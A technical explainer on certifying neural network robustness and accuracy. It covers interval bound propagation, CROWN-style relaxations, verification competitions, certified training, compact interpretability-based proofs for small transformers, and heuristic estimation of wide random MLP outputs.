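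Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) write each interval as a centre and a radius.

1. Give each input an interval of radius ε around its actual value.
2. For a neuron with weights $w_i$, the new centre is the same weighted sum of the old centres that the network would compute. The new radius is $\sum |w_i|\,\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the radius of input i.
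3. Apply ReLU to both ends of the interval. An interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, for example, so its radius falls from 2 to 1.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. At the end, bound the score of each wrong class minus the score of the right class. If all these upper bounds are below zero, no allowed change can alter the network's answer.

The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, and its bounds hold for any weights at all.

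The absolute values in step 2 discard the signs. Suppose one layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, both positive, and the next layer adds them. The result is $2x_1$, which can change by at most 2ε. But each of the two intermediate values can change by 2ε, so the interval for their sum has radius 4ε. The extra 2ε comes from counting $x_2$ twice, although its two contributions cancel.

For a network without ReLU, Mao and colleagues express the difference between the exact radii and those from interval bound propagation in terms of the weight matrices. With two layers, the exact radii come from $|W_2 W_1|$, the entrywise absolute value of the product. Interval bound propagation uses $|W_2|\,|W_1|$, which takes absolute values before multiplying, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel.

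### Five layers of width 1,000

Let the weights be independent normal variables with variance 2/n, the scale that keeps signals steady in a ReLU network. At n = 1,000 a weight has standard deviation 0.045 and average absolute value 0.036. If every input changes by +ε or −ε at random, the change in a first-layer neuron is a sum of 1,000 terms with unrelated signs, and its typical size is $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, or about 1.4ε. The interval radius is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 36ε.

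In the first layer, the interval bound is exact for every neuron. We reach it by changing each input in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. But each neuron needs a different set of changes. The set that moves one neuron by 36ε matches the signs of another neuron's weights for only about half the inputs, so it typically moves that neuron by 1.4ε.

The operator norm again shows that the neurons cannot all reach these limits together. A change of ε in each of 1,000 inputs has length 31.6ε, and the weight matrix, whose norm is about 2.8, turns it into a change of length at most 89ε. If all 1,000 neurons were at their limits, the change would have length 1,130ε. The second layer's intervals are still computed as if this were possible.

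ReLU halves the interval radius on average. If we reverse the signs of all the weights into a neuron, its centre changes sign and its radius stays the same. After ReLU, the radii of the two versions add up to the original radius, wherever the centre lies, and the two versions are equally likely. Each further layer therefore multiplies the interval radius by about 18 instead of 36.

As with the signals, ReLU halves the mean square of a random change and the next layer's weights double it, so the typical change before the activation is 1.4ε in every layer.

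The worst change to any one neuron hardly grows from layer to layer either, as long as ε is small enough that few neurons switch on or off. Each neuron is then a linear function of the inputs. For a neuron in the second layer, each coefficient of that function is a sum of about 500 products of two weights, with one product for each active neuron in the first layer. The products have unrelated signs, so their sum is typically about as large as a single first-layer weight, whose average size is 0.036. Adding their absolute values instead gives 0.64, which is 18 times too large.

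| Layer | Random change | Worst change to one neuron | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4ε | 36ε | 36ε |
| 2 | 1.4ε | 36ε | 640ε |
| 3 | 1.4ε | 36ε | 11,000ε |
| 4 | 1.4ε | 36ε | 200,000ε |
| 5 | 1.4ε | 36ε | 3,600,000ε |

So the worst perturbation removes square-root cancellation only once, however deep the network is, while the interval bound ignores cancellation at every layer. If the inputs have size about 1 and ε is 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, the fifth layer's values have a typical size of 1.4 and can change by about 0.14, but their intervals have a radius of about 14,000.

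In general, each layer after the first multiplies the looseness by about $\sqrt{n/\pi}$. Mao and colleagues derived this rate for two-layer networks. They work with the reciprocal of looseness, which they call tightness, and for two layers without ReLU it is

$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{n\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac n2\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}} ,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At n = 500 it is 0.056. ReLU raises the tightness by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in wide networks, since only half the neurons take part. They also proved that tightness falls at least exponentially with depth, and measured the same pattern in convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

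Smaller starting weights don't make the intervals tighter relative to each neuron's true range. They can stop the intervals from growing, but they shrink the true range by the same factor.

### How sensitive random networks really are

A random network has adversarial examples even before training. In the five-layer example, changing every input by about 0.04 in the worst direction can bring a typical neuron in the last layer to zero, while random changes of that size move it by only 0.06. The worst-case changes have a larger effect because the small contributions from all 1,000 inputs have the same sign.

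The calculation treats the network as linear near the input, although a perturbation also switches some neurons on or off. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) controls this effect with a net of points and a union bound, the same tools used to bound the norm of a random matrix. At each point of the net, the proof bounds the norms of the linear maps between layers, then bounds how much the switching neurons can change those maps.

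A network might still be much more sensitive at some inputs than at a typical one. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it, over all pairs of inputs. Different inputs activate different neurons, so this is a maximum over a huge number of linear maps. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) reports the first sharp lower bound for random ReLU networks that matches a known upper bound. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves an upper bound for networks with $L$ hidden layers, $d$ inputs and a width $N$ of at least a constant times $L^3 d \ln(N/d)$. These networks are far wider than their input.

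These typical-case bounds don't cover trained weights, so a guarantee for a trained network requires a calculation on that network.

### Keeping track of more correlations

The easiest alternative to intervals is to multiply the operator norms of the layers. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the five-layer example, each of the first four matrices has norm 2.8 and the weights of a single neuron in the fifth layer form a vector of length 1.4. The product is about 90, so a perturbation of length 31.6ε can change the neuron by at most 2,900ε.

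The product of the operator norms gives a bound about 80 times the true worst case, compared with 100,000 times for the intervals. An operator norm accounts for cancellation within a layer, because one input vector can't push every neuron to its limit at once. But the product still allows for each layer's output to point in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. In a random network of any width, this makes the bound looser by a factor of 2.8 per layer.

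Linear relaxation keeps a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. The best-known version is a family of methods called CROWN. If a neuron's interval lies entirely above or below zero, its ReLU is simply linear, and we call the neuron stable. If the interval runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the neuron is unstable, and two straight lines enclose its ReLU:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

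We start from the output and work backwards, replacing each neuron by one of its lines, until we have a linear function of the inputs. We take absolute values only at the end, so contributions like the two copies of $x_2$ in the small example cancel. If every neuron is stable, the result is exact. In the random network with ε = 1/255, about 8% of the first layer's neurons are unstable, and each one loosens the bound because it is allowed to take its own worst value within its lines. A version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to make the final bound as tight as possible.

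More detailed formulas sometimes give worse results. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), CROWN did better than intervals on small models but worse on an attention layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

CROWN also has a specific weakness when the limit applies to the total length of a perturbation and not to each input separately. The allowed perturbations then fill a ball, but the method encloses the ball in a box to construct its lines. In n dimensions the corners of the box are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, worked out the cost for a single ReLU layer and a ball of radius ρ around zero. If $a_i$ are the slopes that contribute to the error, the lower bound loses

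$$\rho \sum_i |a_i| \quad\text{with the box, and}\quad \rho \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2} \quad\text{with the ball.}$$

For n equal slopes, this is again the difference between n and $\sqrt{n}$.

Chiu and colleagues found the second formula with semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that can represent products of neuron values as well as the values themselves. A full semidefinite bound for a network has an unknown for every pair of neurons, so it captures relations between neurons that CROWN ignores. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, which makes it impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN instead adds one number per layer to CROWN.

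The table compares these methods by verified accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. An attack that searches for adversarial examples gives an upper limit on this share. The results are for a small network that classifies handwritten digits and a larger one, with 65,000 neurons, that classifies photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Times are per image, except for the product of norms, which is calculated once for the whole network.

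| Method | Digits | Time | Photographs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 s | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN (splits neurons into cases) | 36% | 302 s | 5% | 289 s |
| Product of operator norms | 29% | 0.02 s | 47.5% | 1.2 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 s | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Full semidefinite bound | 53% | 0.3 h | too slow | |
| Upper limit from attacks | 54% | | 72.5% | |

On the digits, the full semidefinite bound leaves almost no gap. On the photographs, simply multiplying norms did far better than five minutes of case-splitting per image. But this comparison favours the norms, because Chiu and colleagues had trained all the networks to keep that product small and limited the overall length of the perturbations. When the limit applies to each input separately, CROWN does not have to enclose a ball in a box, and methods based on it perform best.

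### Exact verification

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a given property somewhere in an input region is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because we can easily check a proposed violation by running the network. To show that it is NP-hard, we can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network with one hidden layer.

Each variable is an input x between 0 and 1, and its negation is 1 − x. A clause with parts a, b and c gets the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so when every input is 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To exclude values in between, the second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly when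 some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

The annual competition for verification tools uses 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, because the right answers are known in advance. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that, because of the hardness result, verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true property.

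Complete verifiers mostly use branch-and-bound. If the linear bound is too loose to settle a question, the program picks an unstable neuron and considers separately the cases where its input is positive and where it is negative. The neuron's ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so both bounds improve. The program stops working on a case when its bound is good enough, and otherwise splits it again. With k unstable neurons there can be $2^k$ cases. The random network above has about 79 unstable neurons in its first layer alone, so the program can finish in a reasonable time only if it settles most cases early.

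*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) report how well current tools prove properties of networks. Each question gives a network, an input region and a property, and a tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Proving a network's average accuracy is a different task, because the proof has to cover all its inputs. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch-and-bound, won both times. In the main track it settled 2,575 questions in 2025, 1,493 of them by proof, and 3,164 out of 3,373 in 2026, 1,982 by proof. The two sets of questions differ, so the increase doesn't measure progress. The runner-up in 2026 settled 3,108 questions, and its developers wrote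 it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

| Networks in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware detection | 0.1 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generated images of a road | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

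The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. The road networks are the largest in the table, but only five numbers vary in each question. The photograph networks are much smaller, and their questions are hard partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, left out images that plain CROWN could verify.

The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. In 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of 2,400 points on 24 sets of questions worth 100 points each, so it must have settled some of the VGG-16 questions, by proof or by counterexample. The results for language models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies properties of single attention layers in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, but not of the models' final outputs.

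The collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each, show how much the splitting adds. Of the 186 properties, 139 are true. A deliberately simple tool that used only α-CROWN proved 54 of these, and another that used plain intervals but split the input region into smaller and smaller boxes proved 85. Both leading tools proved all 139. Splitting the input region works well with five inputs because small boxes leave few neurons unstable, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

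How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network represents its function. One set of competition questions comes from a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Rounding errors affect the competition too. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while networks run in floating-point arithmetic. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they specified which software version to use for checking counterexamples. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

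### Training networks that are easy to bound

Certified training changes the network instead of the method of proof. In its simplest form, each training step computes interval bounds for the allowed perturbations and reduces the error at the worst scores within those bounds. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems.

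They also worked out when interval bounds are exact. In a two-layer network without ReLU, an input's contribution to an output is a sum with one term for each neuron in between. The bounds are exact if and only if, for every input and output, the nonzero terms in this sum all have the same sign, so that none of them cancel.

This condition is very restrictive. The combined matrix $W_2W_1$ of a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries. If the condition holds and no weight is zero, the signs of one row and one column determine all the others, so only 1,999 of the million signs are free.

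Mao and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10, using a four-layer network and a perturbation limit of 2/255 for each input. In the table, certified accuracy means the same as verified accuracy, and its values come from strong verifiers, not from intervals alone. The looseness is the reciprocal of the tightness they measured for very small perturbations.

| Training method | Accuracy | Looseness of intervals | Certified accuracy |
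|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 81.2% | about 1,000 | not given |
| COLT (no interval bounds) | 78.4% | 110 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R (intervals with a small weight) | 78.2% | 30 | 62.0% |
| SABR (intervals for part of the region) | 75.6% | 5.5 | 57.7% |
| Intervals for the whole region | 63.0% | 1.2 | 51.3% |

With a limit of 2/255, full interval training reduces the looseness almost to 1 but lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with training on adversarial examples. With a limit of 8/255, the looseness falls to 1.02 and accuracy is 27 points lower. But the network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 has intervals that are still 30 times too wide. It keeps much of its cancellation, and the verifier makes up for the loose intervals by tracking correlations and splitting cases. At 8/255, where more neurons are unstable, the methods that rely more heavily on intervals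 reached a higher certified accuracy, about 31% against 28% for IBP-R.

Width and depth also have different effects after training. When Mao and colleagues used interval training on networks with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network kept improving that accuracy, though by less and less. Before training, the looseness of the bounds grows exponentially with depth but only as a power of the width, so training has to remove more cancellation in deeper networks.

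By 2026 the best methods combined interval bounds with adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues report a seven-layer network with 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.0% certified accuracy when each pixel can change by up to 2/255. At 8/255, the same design reaches 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained without regard to certification reach well over 90% accuracy on these images.

Verification has become a bottleneck for these networks as well. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six such networks undecided. A wider version of the 2/255 network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. For the wider network, 14.3% of the questions were undecided, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the undecided questions had been provable, the wider network would have had the higher certified accuracy, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

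## Proofs about a small trained transformer: length against tightness

A proof of a network's overall accuracy must cover every possible input, so the proof's length becomes a problem as well as the looseness of its bounds.

Suppose a network reads four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. We understand the main part of the network's output, but 600 small leftover terms also contribute. Each is +1 or −1 and depends on two of the four numbers, with 100 terms for each of the six pairs of positions. If the signs are unrelated, the leftover terms add up to about $\sqrt{600}$, or 24, for a typical input and about 130 for the worst one.

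| Method of proof | Additions | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Add all 600 terms for every input | 10 billion | 130 |
| Add the 100 terms for each pair exactly, then add the six largest results | 2.5 million | 230 |
| Bound each term by 1 | 600 | 600 |

The second method gives a much shorter proof than the first because there are only 4,096 possible pairs of numbers. It accounts for cancellation within each group of 100 terms but not between groups. This proof is enough if the understood part always favours the right answer by 250, but we need the longer proof if that margin is only 150.

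Dividing n terms into m equal groups gives a bound of about $m\sqrt{n/m} = \sqrt{mn}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The ratio of this bound to the typical sum therefore grows from about 1 with a single group to $\sqrt{n}$ when every term has its own group.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied this trade-off in 151 small transformers they trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head, and no feed-forward layers. The models' average accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs is 99.92%.

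Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it uses. This network uses a simple one. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one. The attention head copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the network usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly affects the result.

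A proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a model's weights and outputs a percentage. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all, this percentage is no higher than the model's true accuracy. The argument is short and the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the program's run. They count only the operations needed to check the proof. For a matrix's singular values, for example, they count the cost of confirming a proposed answer and not the cost of finding it. (They leave the program's own rounding errors to future work.)

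They wrote 102 versions of the program. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (run the model on every input) | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, cheaper bounds on two parts of the model | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Subcubic, cheapest bounds on the same parts | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

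The names describe how the length grows with the number of values each input number can take.

Without understanding anything about a model, we could shorten the brute-force proof by running the model on some of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong. Proving 95.3% accuracy that way would take about 95% of the brute-force proof's operations, while the cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of them.

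The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4% on average, while the true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

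### How understanding shortens the proof

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It holds two numbers in the input fixed, the largest and the last. The last number has a special role because the model gives its answer at that position. If some mixture of other numbers could make the model answer wrongly, then copies of just one of them, filling the same places, could too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. There are about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other.

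The subcubic proofs avoid checking all these combinations by using how attention depends on size. A number 4 below the largest gets less than 1% of the largest number's weight, so it hardly matters which number it is. For each case the proof specifies a gap, usually between 1 and 5. If all the smaller numbers are below the largest by at least the gap, the proof assumes the worst about their values and treats them together. It counts inputs with a number inside the gap as wrong, which gives up about 6.9% of inputs in the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. A simple search for the right gaps takes longer than running the model on every input, but the proof only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

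The subcubic proofs also bound separately some contributions that the cubic proof adds up exactly. The resulting bound can be very loose when two contributions depend on the same number y. If one is k(y) plus something small and the other is −k(y) plus something small, they nearly cancel, but bounding them separately allows y to differ between the two. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by moving the average part of one contribution into the other before bounding them. The average guarantee is 34.9% without this step and 70.2% with it, for about the same number of operations.

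### How leftover errors weaken the guarantee

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix, the product of four smaller matrices. Its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest, so a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number, describes the matrix almost completely. A proof can use that direction to avoid multiplying the matrices in full, but then it has to bound the rest of the matrix.

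To do this, Gross and colleagues removed the largest one or two singular directions from each of the four matrices and accounted for them exactly. The four remainders look like random noise, and the leftover error is their product. What matters is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this product, since that is the most by which the error can favour one number over another. For a product of two matrices A and B, they use the bound

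$$\max_{r,i,j}\big[(AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}\big] \le \max_r \sum_k |A_{rk}|\, \max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}) .$$

This avoids multiplying A by B, but taking absolute values discards the signs of A's entries, as in interval bound propagation. Applying the bound repeatedly can avoid every multiplication. The results for one model are as follows.

| Treatment of the four remainders | Largest difference in a row |
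|---|---|
| Multiply them all (true value) | 1.85 |
| Multiply them into two matrices, then use the bound | 5.67 |
| Multiply their four operator norms | 43 |
| Use the bound throughout, with no multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply their four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

Random matrices with similar entries give about 1.31. The true value is roughly four standard deviations higher, so the remainders are not quite pure noise, but most of the expected cancellation still occurs.

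On this scale, the score rises by about 7 when a number increases by 1. The true error therefore corresponds to a difference of about a quarter between two numbers, while the bound of 97 corresponds to a difference of about 14. With that bound, the proof can show that the largest number gets the most attention only when it exceeds every smaller number by about 14 or more, which happens in about 40% of inputs. Replacing the bound of 5.67 with 97 lowers this model's guaranteed accuracy from 64% to 29%.

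At this size the faster bound saves almost no computation, because other parts of the proof take most of the operations. It would matter more in larger models, since the number of operations it needs grows only in proportion to the number of weights in the four matrices.

Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds. But among proofs that treat the score matrix as having a single direction, the bounds were usually tighter for models where that description was more accurate.

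### Proofs for group operations and modular addition

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The proof uses an explanation of the network to build an idealised version of it. Because this version is highly symmetrical, the right answer's score leads the next highest by the same amount for every input, and that lead has to be calculated only once. The proof then bounds the difference between the real and idealised outputs, and counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the bound.

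This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation. An earlier explanation, which describes some of the same structure less completely, guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

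In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder on division by 59. They found that the 512 neurons in the middle layer together approximate an integral. Each neuron acts like a rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles' total area is close to the value the network needs.

The slope of the curve is at most 2, which limits the error of each rectangle. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons and covers every possible input. For the four integrals in Yip and colleagues' main model, the bounds on the relative error are between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors are between 3% and 5%. Part of the difference arises because the rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in others, and these errors partly cancel. They don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

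In these studies, people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the signals in all of a model's layers using a common set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ bounds the error of this description at layer l, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l ,$$

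where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. So each layer may stretch the earlier errors by the largest possible factor, and the new errors never cancel the old ones. With current crosscoders the total is too large to guarantee anything about a full language model, although the bounds for a single feed-forward layer are informative.

Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The paper therefore adds a penalty for this overlap to the crosscoder's training. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full description achieved in a middle layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, compared with 10% without it.

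Other work from 2026 uses verification tools to check explanations on perturbed inputs instead of proving overall accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for parts of image networks, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* does it for simplified replacements of language-model layers.

### Short proofs as a test of understanding

Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks. It became a way of measuring explanations because proofs were so hard to get. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

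The program's output is a valid bound whatever explanation we give it, so a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Other tests are easier for a wrong explanation to pass. Earlier researchers had supported their explanation of the group networks by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which they knew the explanation was false, and the results still favored the explanation.

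A poor bound is harder to interpret. The two proofs that guarantee 64% and 29% for the same model use the same explanation of how it finds the largest number. Their guarantees differ because they use different amounts of computation to bound the remainders. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, it is unreasonable to require an explanation to yield a short proof with a tight bound, because in those cases even a complete account of the algorithm would not provide one.

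Gross and colleagues still maintain that difficulties in proving things about networks are difficulties in understanding them. The work on group networks partly supports this view, because failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to real gaps in their explanation. But the earlier explanation was partly right and still scored 0%, and Wu and colleagues accept that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. So the method is much better at confirming explanations than at rejecting them.

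One possible remedy is to change the network. Gross told Filan about projects that use further training to suppress noise that has no useful effect. Noise from parts that do useful work elsewhere is harder to remove. For example, a network may store many features as nearly perpendicular vectors, and checking that they all are means comparing every pair. Gross suggests replacing these vectors with systematically chosen ones, whose construction guarantees a limit on their overlap.

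Gross and colleagues also suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and using the heuristic estimates that Christiano and colleagues proposed. Treating the four remainders as random gives an estimate of 1.31 for the leftover error, which is far closer to the true value of 1.85 than the worst-case bound of 97 is. But the estimate is too low, so a proof could not use it as an upper bound.

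## Estimating a wide random network's output without a proof

The presumption of independence lets us keep the full benefit of square-root cancellation in an estimate, because we don't have to rule out relations that nobody has noticed. But the estimate lacks the guarantee that a proof provides.

Fermat's last theorem shows how a heuristic estimate can succeed or fail. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists a 1971 argument for the theorem by Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam among earlier uses of heuristic reasoning. The simplest version of such an argument estimates how many solutions $a^k + b^k = c^k$ has in positive whole numbers. Ignoring constants, about $X^{2/k}$ pairs a, b give a sum near X, and a number near X is a kth power with probability about $X^{1/k - 1}$. If we treat the sums as unrelated to the kth powers, we expect about $X^{3/k - 1}$ solutions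 near X. For k = 2, this number grows with X, and there are infinitely many solutions. For k of 4 or more, it shrinks fast enough that the expected total is finite. For k = 3, it stays constant each time X doubles, so the estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, but there are none. Leonhard Euler's argument for k = 3 uses algebraic structure that the estimate leaves out.

Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating the presumption in nearly the same form in 2012. They wanted to formalise it as a heuristic estimator, a procedure that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments about it and revises the estimate as arguments are added. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts sound arguments without accepting spurious ones. A simple version they tried was inadequate.

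The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced this work, has since turned to a narrower question with a measurable answer: can such reasoning estimate a neural network's average output with less compute than running the network?

### The average output of one random network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) answered this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of fully connected layers, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their networks have n inputs, L hidden ReLU layers of width n, and n outputs. The weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The task is to estimate the average of each output over the random inputs, given the weights of one network.

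The weights here are fixed, so the answer differs from one network to the next. Most theory of random networks concerns averages over the weights. If we also averaged over the weights here, every answer would be zero, because the last layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative.

The usual method is to run the network on N random inputs and average the results. The error falls like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many runs. Wu and colleagues instead approximate the distribution of the network's values layer by layer, without running it on any input.

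### One neuron by hand

Suppose a neuron's input Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

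We can use these formulas to follow a signal through two layers.

1. A first-layer neuron adds up independent normal inputs, so its sum is exactly normal. The mean is 0, and the variance is the sum of the neuron's squared weights, which is about 2.
2. After ReLU, the mean is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.399$, or 0.564. The average square is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.564², or 0.682.
3. A second-layer neuron multiplies these values by its own weights and adds them up. Its mean is the weighted sum of the first layer's means, which typically has size 0.8 because the weights have random signs. We know the weights, so we can calculate this sum exactly. Suppose it is 0.8. The variance is about 2 × 0.682, or 1.36.
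4. This sum is only approximately normal, but we treat it as normal and apply the formulas again. The mean after ReLU is 0.97 and the variance is 0.86.

With 10,000 sampled inputs, the estimate of this last mean would typically be off by 0.009. The calculation's error comes from ignoring the covariances between first-layer neurons in step 3 and from treating the sum as normal in step 4. Both errors shrink as the network gets wider.

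### Covariances and Hermite expansions

Two first-layer neurons share the same inputs, so their values are correlated. Their covariance C is a sum of n weight products whose signs are unrelated, so its typical size is $2/\sqrt{n}$. At width 256 that is 0.125, compared with each neuron's variance of 2.

To find the covariance after ReLU, Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion. It writes a function as a sum of polynomials, chosen so that the first few terms give the best possible approximation, in mean square, for a normal input. For two jointly normal inputs, the covariance of the outputs is

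$$a_1 b_1 C + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_2 b_2 C^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\, a_3 b_3 C^3 + \dots$$

Here $a_k$ is the kth derivative of the first neuron's average output with respect to the mean μ of its input, and $b_k$ is the same for the second neuron. For first-layer neurons, $a_1$ is 0.5 and $a_2$ is 0.28. With C = 0.125, the first term is 0.031 and the second is 0.0006, 2% as large. This ratio falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a wide network the first term is enough.

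The shortcut fails for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. In that case C is 2, and the first term gives 0.5 instead of the correct 0.68, however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances directly, as in step 2, and use a similar approach for higher-order terms that involve the same neuron more than once.

### Cumulants and the corrections that shrink with width

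Means and covariances describe a normal distribution completely. They are the first two orders of a series of numbers called cumulants, and a normal distribution's higher cumulants are all zero. The third cumulant of a single variable is the average cube of its deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided its distribution is.

If the first layer's outputs $h_j$ were independent, the third cumulant of a second-layer sum with weights $w_j$ would be

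$$\sum_{j=1}^n w_j^3\, \kappa_3(h_j).$$

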